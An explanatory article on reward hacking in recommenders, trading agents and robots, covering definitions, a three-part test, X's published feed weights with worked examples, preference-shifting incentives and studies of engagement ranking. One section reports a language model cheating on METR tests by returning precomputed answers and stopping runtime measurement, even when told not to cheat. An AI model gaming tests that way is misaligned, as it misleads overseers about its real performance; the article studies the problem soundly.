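# Reward hacking in deployed systems: recommenders, trading agents and robots

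## What is reward hacking, and what counts as a case of it in a deployed system?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system does well on the measure its builders gave it to maximise but badly at what people wanted from it. Researchers have mostly documented it in video games, simulations and, lately, tests of language models. It can also appear, or people fear that it will, in deployed systems such as feeds that rank posts by clicks, trading programs built to make a profit, and robots rewarded only for finishing a job.

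*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their builders, mentions a house-tidying robot whose goal is to minimise visible clutter. Suppose twenty toys lie on the floor and the robot earns a point for each toy its camera can no longer see. These points are the *reward*, the number that training or design pushes a system to maximise. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. The household wants every toy on the right shelf. That is the *true objective*, whether or not anyone can measure it. The builder had no sensor for it and instead used a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that serves as the reward in its place. In this example, the proxy is the number of toys out of view.

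Now suppose that shelving a toy takes a minute and pushing it under the sofa takes ten seconds. In ten minutes, a policy of shelving earns ten points. A policy of pushing everything under the sofa earns all twenty in three minutes and twenty seconds, but the shelves stay empty. Trial-and-error learning (*reinforcement learning*) favours whatever scores better, so it will tend to produce the second policy. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true objective or leaves it unserved. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for much the same thing and attributes the problem to how the designer specified the task, not to the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it is more likely to discover that pushing toys under the sofa scores higher.

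An *omitted term* is anything people care about that the reward leaves out. Omission does not always do damage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the first formal treatment of the subject, gives the example of a robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, increasing the reward never leaves the owner worse off. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2. Roughly, omission is harmless only if everything left out is worth no more in total than any single thing included. This is easy to check for three rooms but much harder for a feed with millions of users, and the paper's theorems suggest that proxies this safe are rare.

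Economists had encountered the problem decades earlier. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

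### The 2016 paper and the boat

The usual reference for the term is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which lists reward hacking as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper defines it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes, and if it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it might make more messes. The paper uses the same robot to illustrate Goodhart's law. The amount of bleach a cleaner uses ordinarily tracks the amount of cleaning done, but a robot that earns reward for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

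"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives the example of an ad-placement algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type. This makes those ads more popular, until clicks no longer indicate which ads are useful. The paper suggests that companies could catch such faults in testing, or replace the system and lose some revenue temporarily, and it treats agents that act over longer periods as a greater concern.

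Amodei and colleagues distinguished reward hacking from negative side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase in its path. The definition above covers both, because a robot that breaks a vase to finish sooner has raised its reward at the expense of something its owner cared about. Most cases in feeds, trading agents and robots involve something the reward left out.

The best-known example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other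 boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

### Feeds, trading agents and robots

Skalse and colleagues name content recommendation, algorithmic trading and autonomous vehicles as settings where failures of this kind could be catastrophic. In a feed, the reward is usually some form of *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, and it omits whether people are better off for what they saw. A trading agent's reward is profit, which omits risk, such as the size of a *drawdown* (the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far). A robot's reward is completing the task, which omits the safety of anyone or anything in its way.

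A user's *stated preference* is what they say they want when asked, which can differ from what their clicks suggest. A *sparse reward* arrives only when the task succeeds. Since a learner may take a very long time to succeed by chance, engineers often add rewards for progress, which gives a *shaped reward*. Krakovna and colleagues classify the boat's targets as reward shaping, because points along the route changed the best policy from racing to circling. Most reinforcement learning also applies a *discount factor*, a number below one that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a point two steps away counts as 0.81. A *constraint* is a limit that the policy must respect no matter how much reward it would gain by breaking it.

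### A test

Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk that opens with the boat, remarked that with reward hacking "you kind of know it when you see it". That works for a boat on fire. With a feed or a delivery robot, where plenty of things go wrong for plenty of reasons, an explicit test is safer. A failure in a deployed system counts as reward hacking if three things hold:

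1. The system was optimising a quantity that someone can state.
2. That quantity rose, or the policy gave good reason to expect it to rise.
3. The true objective suffered as a result.

The quantity being optimised must also have been a plausible proxy for the true objective to begin with. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require that the two correlate under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. In their traffic example, average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally, so speed is a fair proxy until a system optimises it hard. A system that maximises the exact opposite of what its owner wants also does harm, but this isn't reward hacking because its reward was never a proxy for the owner's goal.

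The usual sign of reward hacking is a reward that rises while the real measure of the task gets worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises engineers to log task metrics separately from the training reward, because the test requires both. The definition mentions expectation mainly because of trading. An agent can take a bet because its average profit is high and then lose everything in the account, and the reward may still be at fault even though profit fell that day.

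"Suffered" implies a comparison, and the choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. Suppose users rate their satisfaction at 6 out of 10 with a feed that shows the newest posts first, 5 with one ranked by engagement, and 4 with no feed at all. Laidlaw and colleagues compare a policy with the ordinary behaviour that made the proxy look reasonable; if that was the newest-first feed, the engagement ranking did harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare it with what would have happened if no agent had been deployed, and by that standard the engagement ranking is an improvement. They also object to the common practice of comparing a system with the best possible policy, since a system can do worse than that and still do good. For reward hacking, the newest-first feed seems the better baseline because the question is what effect the optimisation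 had. The no-agent baseline suits the separate decision of whether to run a feed at all.

### What the test rules out

A software fault counts as reward hacking only when the system exploits it to do better by its own measure. A coding error that makes a trading program send the same order a thousand times does not qualify, even if the losses are enormous, because the program gains nothing by that measure. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that had to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which an error in the simulated physics made possible. This is reward hacking because training found the error through the higher reward it produced.

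Mistakes in unfamiliar conditions are harder to separate from reward hacking, since the behaviour can look the same. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations even though its reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game agent that is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level were closely correlated, and the agent learned to head for the end. If the coin is placed somewhere else, the agent misses it and its reward falls.

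The same contrast applies to driverless cars. A car that has never encountered a flood and drives into the water has made a mistake that earns it no extra reward. A car that drives through floods because its reward counts only arrival time is reward hacking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the distinction on the specification. An incorrect specification can lead a system to game it, while one that several different goals would satisfy in training can lead the system to learn the wrong goal. A single system can have both problems.

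Some cases are hard to classify. One set of models for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) counts this as reward hacking. By the test above, it looks more like a mistake in new conditions, because accuracy and usefulness fell together once the scans came from elsewhere. Rogero could fairly answer that the quantity in question was accuracy on the original scans, which did go up. The only way to settle the matter is to write down the exact quantity before arguing about whether the case is reward hacking.

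In misuse, someone intends the harm. If a trader tells an agent to mislead other traders and it does, no proxy has diverged from what the trader wanted. The distinction is less clear when outsiders exploit a proxy. A spam ring that fakes likes to raise its posts' ranking is misusing the feed, but it relies on the same gap between likes and value that a ranking algorithm could find unaided.

### Whose objective?

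Definitions of reward hacking disagree about whose objective is the true one. Amodei and colleagues refer to the designer's intent, and Skalse and colleagues to the intentions of users. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on deploying reinforcement learning, refers to the intention of whoever specified the reward, and gives the example of a delivery robot that throws the mail in the garbage so that it has no undelivered mail. As with the boat, these differences hardly matter for the robot, because everybody wanted the mail delivered.

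For a feed that earns its owner money, whether a change counts as reward hacking depends on which objective is treated as the true one. Suppose that a new ranking model raises viewing time by 5 percent and advertising income with it, while more users tell surveys that they regret the time and the posts in circulation get angrier. If the true objective is the owner's profit, this is not reward hacking, because profit rose along with viewing time, its proxy. If the true objective is what users want on reflection, the case passes all three parts of the test. If it is the public's interest in a tolerable political climate, the case would pass even if every user were delighted with the feed.

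*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists both the boat race and recommenders that promote emotionally extreme content to increase engagement as examples of reward hacking. Grouping them is defensible only if we judge the recommender by the users' or the public's objective. OpenAI's agent did not race as the company intended, whereas the feed's owner may have got exactly what it wanted, which is why some critics blame company incentives. The owner may also come to see the result as a failure, since users who regret the time they spent watching can leave, and viewing time was then a poor proxy even for profit. A claim that a feed is reward hacking is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose objective suffered.

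### Training reward and instruction

Since about 2025 people have used the term mostly for language models that cheat on tests, which has added another ambiguity. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. The model's code found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and stopped the system from measuring the real running time. METR notes in a footnote that the model receives no reward for its scores on METR's tests, but takes the cheating as evidence of what earlier training had reinforced.

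A training reward changes the policy by making whatever behavior earns it more likely. An instruction such as "make as much profit as you can" works only through the model's reading of the text, and succeeding or failing at it doesn't change the model unless someone later trains on the result. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking in the training sense, as models converging on unintended solutions that earn high reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) extends the idea to instructions by treating the user's prompt as the proxy and the user's unstated intent as the true objective.

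The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues for two separate terms, "misspecified-reward exploitation" for exploiting a flawed reward in training and "task gaming" for cheating on an instructed task, and shows that each can occur without the other. A model can learn flattery from a reward that favours it when there is no test to cheat on. A model can also come to cheat on tests even if every outcome in training was labelled correctly. METR's explanation of o3's behaviour is therefore plausible, but other explanations are possible.

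The two cases also differ in whether the system can identify the intended goal. The boat agent had no concept of a race, whereas o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its cheating plans adhered to the user's intention. Better wording didn't help much either. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs both with and without the added instruction "Please do not cheat", though with only 20 runs per prompt, small differences mean little.

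If a feed's ranking model was trained to predict clicks, or a robot learned by trial and error, the objective was part of training, and engineers can look for the fault in the reward. When a language model is told to run a trading account, profit is a goal in the prompt and may never have shaped the model's training. Anyone investigating its losses therefore has to examine both the wording of the instruction and any behavior the model learned in training.

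## How does a feed turn clicks and replies into a ranking?

When someone opens a ranked feed, software gathers candidate posts, predicts how that person would react to each one, combines each post's predictions into a single score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Outsiders know most about the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, because in August 2026 the company published the weight it gives each kind of reaction. The design is ordinary. When Twitter released an earlier version in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use.

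### Gathering posts and predicting reactions

Most candidate posts come either from accounts the user follows or from a search across the whole network. According to the notes to X's code (X, 2026), the search uses one neural network to convert the user's features and past activity into a list of numbers and another to do the same for every post, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code by an author who used AI to help read it, reports that a request gathers a few thousand candidates, of which 50 survive scoring and 35 reach the screen.

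A larger model, adapted from the Grok language model, then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate post. These include the probabilities that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it.

X trains this model only to predict reactions, so correctly predicting that nobody will like a post counts as a success. The push towards engagement comes afterwards, when the system turns the predictions into a score and sorts posts by it. In the terms of the previous section, the score is the reward, and the policy is to show whatever scores highest. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system, so the weights in the score are one of the few places where a person decides what the feed should favour.

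### The score

Each prediction has a weight. The system multiplies every probability by its weight and adds up the results:

Score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the August weights. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, and a reply 5. Copying the post's link, usually to send it to someone outside X, has a weight of 20. Four reactions count against a post: blocking the author (−31.2), tapping "not interested" (−43.2), muting the author (−58.8) and reporting the post (−234).

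The sum is an expected value. If X added half a point for every like and subtracted 234 for every report, the score would be the average number of points from showing this post to this person once.

This example compares two posts by accounts the user follows, one calm and pleasant and the other written to provoke. The probabilities below are invented, and those for all other reactions are set to zero.

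| Reaction | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Provocative post: probability | Provocative post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| Score | | | 0.077 | | 0.148 |

The provocative post scores nearly twice as high as the other, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. Almost all of its score comes from replies. It would rank second only if its report probability rose above about 0.0008. The ranking therefore depends on whether the model can distinguish five reports in ten thousand views from eight, which is hard because reports are so rare.

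### Why probabilities and not counts

The weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will do something, and the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Within days of the release, however, people were dividing 234 by 0.5 and claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. Trade coverage encouraged the mistake. Social Media Today, for example, described replies and quotes as worth around five points "per action", though it added that penalties apply only to the viewer concerned. X's engineers added a clarification to the code on 14 August, as Antipov recounts.

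The clarification also explains why the report weight is so large. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it is exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term takes away 468/1000 of what the like term adds, or a little under half. With a weight of −1, it would take away only 0.2 percent, so reports would have almost no effect. Because a weight reflects both how much X values a reaction and how often the reaction occurs, the list doesn't directly show X's values. Part of the 20 for a copied link, for example, compensates for how few people copy links.

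Using probabilities also has practical advantages. The model can estimate who would like a post that is a minute old and has no likes yet. Two people can get different rankings of the same posts. A group that organises to report a post cannot subtract a fixed amount from its score for everyone. However, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports might still affect the feed through training data or moderation.

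X then adjusts this sum. It multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and that of a third by about 0.44, so that one account doesn't fill the screen. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If a post's expected penalties outweigh its expected gains, X moves its score into a narrow range just above zero, below the score of every post with a positive sum. Finally, X breaks up runs of similar posts.

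Outsiders can't confirm that X's servers use the published settings, a doubt that several readers raised under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The settings also change. Mick, a user who read the code as it stood in early December 2026, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, while a report was still −234. If an ordinary reply is still worth 5, the provocative post in the table still scores higher, by 0.154 to 0.097.

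### What the negative terms miss

This reward includes heavy penalties, so it is more than a crude count of clicks. Narayanan welcomed the weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave to negative feedback because it let users improve their own feeds by telling the system what they didn't want. But the penalties cover only harm that leads the viewer to tap one of four buttons.

Someone who spends twenty minutes arguing with a stranger usually doesn't tap "not interested" or any similar button. They might regret the time by the evening, but they seemed interested while they were arguing. The score counts their reply and long visit in the post's favor.

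The score leaves out people who aren't looking at the feed. Suppose a false rumour about a schoolteacher is circulating among people who enjoy it. Every term in the score concerns what those viewers will do, and they will like the post and pass it on. The teacher hears about the rumour from a friend, opens the link and reports it. According to Antipov, the ranking counts a negative action only if the post reached the person through their home feed, so the teacher's report doesn't count. X has a good reason for that rule, since otherwise any group chat could organise a mass report. Separate moderation systems remove or hide posts that break the rules, so the gap is limited to allowed posts that harm someone other than the viewer.

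The model also scores each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets X reuse them for a few minutes. However, seeing forty infuriating posts in an evening may harm a user even if any one of them alone would not. The variety step and the model's access to the user's recent history partly correct for this, but no term in the formula measures the effect of the whole evening on the user.

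These are all omitted terms in the sense used in the previous section. The next section examines whether the omissions do measurable damage.

### YouTube and Facebook change their proxies

Companies have known for a long time that their proxies were flawed, and have replaced them more than once.

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Suppose one viewer in ten clicks on a video with a lurid thumbnail and leaves after 20 seconds, while one in twenty-five clicks on a plainer video and stays for six minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the lurid video ahead, 0.10 to 0.04, but ranking by expected viewing time puts the plainer one ahead, 14.4 seconds to 2. YouTube switched to viewing time in 2012. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 percent, and that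 the company accepted the loss because it thought viewing time was better evidence of what people valued.

That was probably right, but an hour that someone regrets counts as much as an hour they are glad of. YouTube later added surveys asking viewers to rate what they had watched. X has moved partly the other way, toward counting time. Narayanan approved of the 2023 formula for apparently leaving out predictions of how long a user would linger on a post, since people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula gives each predicted second a weight of 0.004. At face value, ten predicted seconds add 0.04, nearly as much as the calm post earned from likes. However, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the model may scale its time predictions in a way that changes their real contribution.

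In 2016 Facebook added reactions such as a heart and an angry face alongside the like button, and from 2017 its ranking counted each reaction as five likes. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported this in the Washington Post in 2021, working from internal documents. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and so indicated a stronger response. It did, but the ranking gave an angry response as much weight as an affectionate one.

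In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Under weights that the Wall Street Journal later published, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to that of four likes later that year, and to zero in September 2020. Merrill and Oremus reported that, after the last change, the company's researchers found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content but used Facebook as much as before. If so, the extra weight on anger had not been increasing activity. Meta, Facebook's owner, now says the feed aims to show people posts they "find valuable", a true objective that no sensor can measure.

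### The reply weight at X

Facebook could set the weight for anger to zero because users labelled their anger by choosing the emoji. X has no such label for replies, so its formula counts furious and friendly ones under the same term.

The weight on replies has fallen over the years. In the first weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the revised figure as 13.5, with a repost still at 1. By August 2026 it was 5. The comparison is loose because the prediction model changed in between and the weights depend partly on how common each reaction is.

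404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as writing in August 2026 that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more such posts. Ragebait is content designed to make people angry enough to respond. Bier added that X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" the previous month, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

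*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the published code adds a bonus of 15 to the base reply weight of 5 when the post is original and the author and viewer follow each other. This raises the weight to 20, a fourfold increase rather than a fifteenfold one. Most likely, Bier remembered the number 15 but mistook the addition for a multiplication, though X might also have changed the setting between July and the mid-August release. The fall in ragebait is harder to assess because he published no data on it.

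The mechanism is plausible, however, and it doesn't penalise ragebait. Suppose the calm post from the table is by a friend and the provocative one is by a stranger, whose score is therefore multiplied by 0.75 and falls from 0.148 to 0.111. With the old reply weight, the friend's post scores 0.077 and ranks below the stranger's. The new weight raises the friend's reply term from 0.05 to 0.20 and the total to 0.227, which puts the friend's post well ahead. The stranger's post still scores 0.111 but now appears lower in the feed.

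If the provocative post is also by a friend, its reply term becomes 1.0 and its total 0.898, about four times the score of the calm friend's post. Before the change, it scored twice as much. X has in effect used friendship as a stand-in for tone, assuming that people mostly reply to friends for friendly reasons. That may well be true, but among friends who enjoy a fight, the new weight boosts provocative posts more than the old one did.

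Bier also denied that the algorithm still favours replies. His claim is defensible even though a reply has ten times the weight of a like. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used data from autumn 2024. Replies were 6.8 percent of users' interactions in that data, according to 404 Media, so there were at most about fourteen likes for each reply. A tenfold weight does little more than compensate for that, so on average the formula needn't favour replies over likes. It does favour individual posts that draw far more replies than usual, and making people angry or asking a good question is an easy way to write one.

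Mick reports that X took a more direct approach in November 2026, when it introduced labels for posts that appear to fish for replies. Mick quotes X's description of the effect: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Without its reply points, the provocative post in the table would score −0.102, too low to compete with other posts. Mick couldn't confirm that the labels already affect the live ranking, because one switch isn't in the public code. The labels' success also depends on a second proxy, an automatic check that has to recognise bait.

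At least by Bier's account, X's own objective suffered, because the metric it had chosen was producing results it didn't want.

### The feedback loop

So far we have treated the probabilities as fixed, but in a working feed they change. The model's main input is the user's past behavior, which depends on what the feed showed them.

If only its reply probability changes, the provocative post scores 0.048 at 3 percent and stays behind the calm post, but at 4 percent it scores 0.098 and takes first place. Someone who loses their temper twice in a week might move the prediction by that much. Similar posts then rise, so the user sees more of them and has more occasions to reply, which gives the model more evidence that they reply to such posts. The prediction may be accurate at every stage, since the user really is more likely to reply than before, even though they never said they wanted more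 arguments. Epstein and colleagues found signs of such a loop on X, where the algorithm apparently learned more from rare replies than from common likes.

The same process works against the calm post. If it rarely appears near the top, the user has few chances to respond to it, so the system collects little evidence that could correct a low estimate. X does some exploration by occasionally lifting a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, but this is meant to help new posts find an audience and doesn't test whether a particular user would be happier with a different mix of posts.

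People who write posts also adapt to the ranking. Within about a week of the August release, Social Media Today was advising brands to optimise for resharing as the best way to reach more people. If enough of them follow the advice, a copied link becomes weaker evidence that a post was worth sending to anyone, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Mick found that by December the code mentioned a check for "copy link bait".

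Because of these loops, nobody can tell a weight's effect from its size. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but Narayanan pointed out that the posts' reach might have risen by less than twofold or more than fourfold. Measuring the actual change would have required an experiment on live users, which only Twitter could run.

### When changing the user pays

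X's score covers one viewer's reaction to one post, and the sort picks the highest-scoring posts available now, so the system doesn't need to look ahead. Any resulting drift in users' tastes is a by-product. By contrast, a recommender that optimises over a longer period can gain more reward by changing what the user likes.

Suppose a recommender shows one post at a time and earns a point for each click. A user clicks on varied posts 30 percent of the time. They click on posts about a political feud only 20 percent of the time at first, but each one they see makes them more absorbed in the feud and raises that rate by five percentage points, up to 60 percent. A recommender that maximizes only the chance of the next click will always choose a varied post, which averages 3 clicks over ten posts. Ten feud posts would average 4.2 clicks, because the click rate rises from 20 percent on the first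 post to 60 percent on the last two.

A recommender trained to maximise clicks over all ten posts will therefore accept fewer clicks at first to produce a user who is more likely to click later. The discount factor sets how much those later clicks count. With a factor of 0.9, the feud still scores higher than varied posts, by 2.47 to 1.95. With a factor of 0.5, varied posts score higher, by 0.60 to 0.50.

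In a 2022 paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues argued that systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. They studied the effect with simulated users, so their results show that the incentive exists and that a learning algorithm can act on it, but not how far real people's tastes would move.

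This kind of failure would be hard to catch with the penalties described above. A person who has come to enjoy the feud clicks more and reports less, so every term in the score improves. Survey results might improve too, since the person answering has the new tastes. A change of taste also isn't bad in itself. Someone may be grateful to a music service that gradually led them from pop to jazz. Carroll and colleagues proposed comparing the shifts a recommender causes with those that would have happened without it. This at least gives a baseline, though natural drift isn't always good for people either.

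How much this matters depends on how many feeds optimise over long horizons, and some have done so. In 2019, Google researchers reported testing a recommender on live YouTube traffic. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that included later engagement as well as the next click. X's published ranker doesn't optimise over long horizons, although its weight of 4 for following an author gives some credit for future visits.

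Adjusting the weights can lead to the same result more slowly. In a 2023 note quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, Twitter wrote that after setting the initial weights it had "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics". Suppose engineers try two sets of weights on different groups of users for three months and keep whichever brings people back more often. If one set does so by making users keener on arguments, the engineers will keep it. This can happen even if the ranker still chooses one post at a time and no engineer knows why users came back.

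## Do feeds ranked for engagement harm the people who use them?

X's engagement ranking shows people angrier and more hostile posts than a chronological feed would, and users say they don't want the political posts it selects. Lasting damage to their mental health or to how they feel about political opponents is much less certain. Regulators and courts have acted mainly on behalf of teenagers, although researchers have published little experimental evidence on how ranking affects them.

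### What users see and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, judging the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see similar posts on Twitter. They also judged whether political posts were hostile to the other side.

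The largest difference was in anger. The posts that Twitter picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, where a standard deviation measures the ordinary spread of the ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve and you drew one post from each feed at random, the ranked post would be the angrier one about 63 times in 100. For political posts the gap was 0.75 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 70. Ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and people felt worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17.

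Readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion in the survey. Anger rose by 0.27, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. The researchers had expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company wants its users to come back.

Users rated the ranked posts overall slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so the proxy had risen. Judged by users' stated preferences against a newest-first feed, Twitter's ranking was therefore reward hacking in its choice of political posts but not in the feed overall. Much of the public argument about engagement ranking leaves out the result for the overall feed.

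Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side, including their hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People seem to object to hostility mainly when it is aimed at their own side. When the researchers broke ties in the ratings in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without shutting out the other side.

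The audit covers only the top of one platform's feed at one point in time. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the third feed could draw on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. The chronological baseline also reflects some of the algorithm's influence, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them and writers learn what it promotes. The true effect of ranking could therefore be larger than the measured gap.

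Epstein and colleagues, cited in the previous section, studied the same platform in September and October 2024. They recruited 715 American users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party, and gave them a standard questionnaire covering 19 values such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. 404 Media reports that posts from the accounts people followed reflected their values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. Replies accounted for much of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but replied to things they didn't, and those replies apparently fed the loop described earlier.

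This study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch, and 404 Media reports the direction of the correlation but not its size. A post that conflicts with someone's values also doesn't necessarily harm them, since a person who cares about tolerance may be glad to have seen an intolerant post and answered it. Milli and colleagues asked people directly whether they wanted such posts, so their audit is better evidence that users are getting posts they would rather not see.

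### Seven weeks on a different feed

An angry post may upset someone for an evening without changing their opinions. To measure longer-term effects, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

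Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political views to the right. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely than those who didn't to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. About 25 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20 percent of those who didn't. They were also more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, and engagement rose by 0.14.

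Two other outcomes, party loyalty and *affective polarisation* (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one), didn't change. The estimates for both were close to zero and precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. Life satisfaction and other measures of well-being didn't change either, a finding that matters more for the question of harm but has attracted less attention.

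X's algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 percent more often. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in it, and liberal posts about 3 percent more likely. Even among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of the political posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4 percent in the chronological one. This may help explain why Epstein and colleagues found that the mismatch with values was worse for Democrats, although their data are from a year later.

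A political shift to the right or left is not in itself a harm. But the experiment shows that a feed can move people's politics as a side effect of a score with no term for politics, though Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Ranking for engagement could still be enough to produce the tilt. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform.

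The design has weaknesses. Most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85 percent said they had done so always or most of the time. The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents. Several individual results have p-values of around 0.02, which would be weak evidence on their own, though the evidence for the combined index is stronger, with a p-value of 0.004.

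### Why Meta's experiments found no effect

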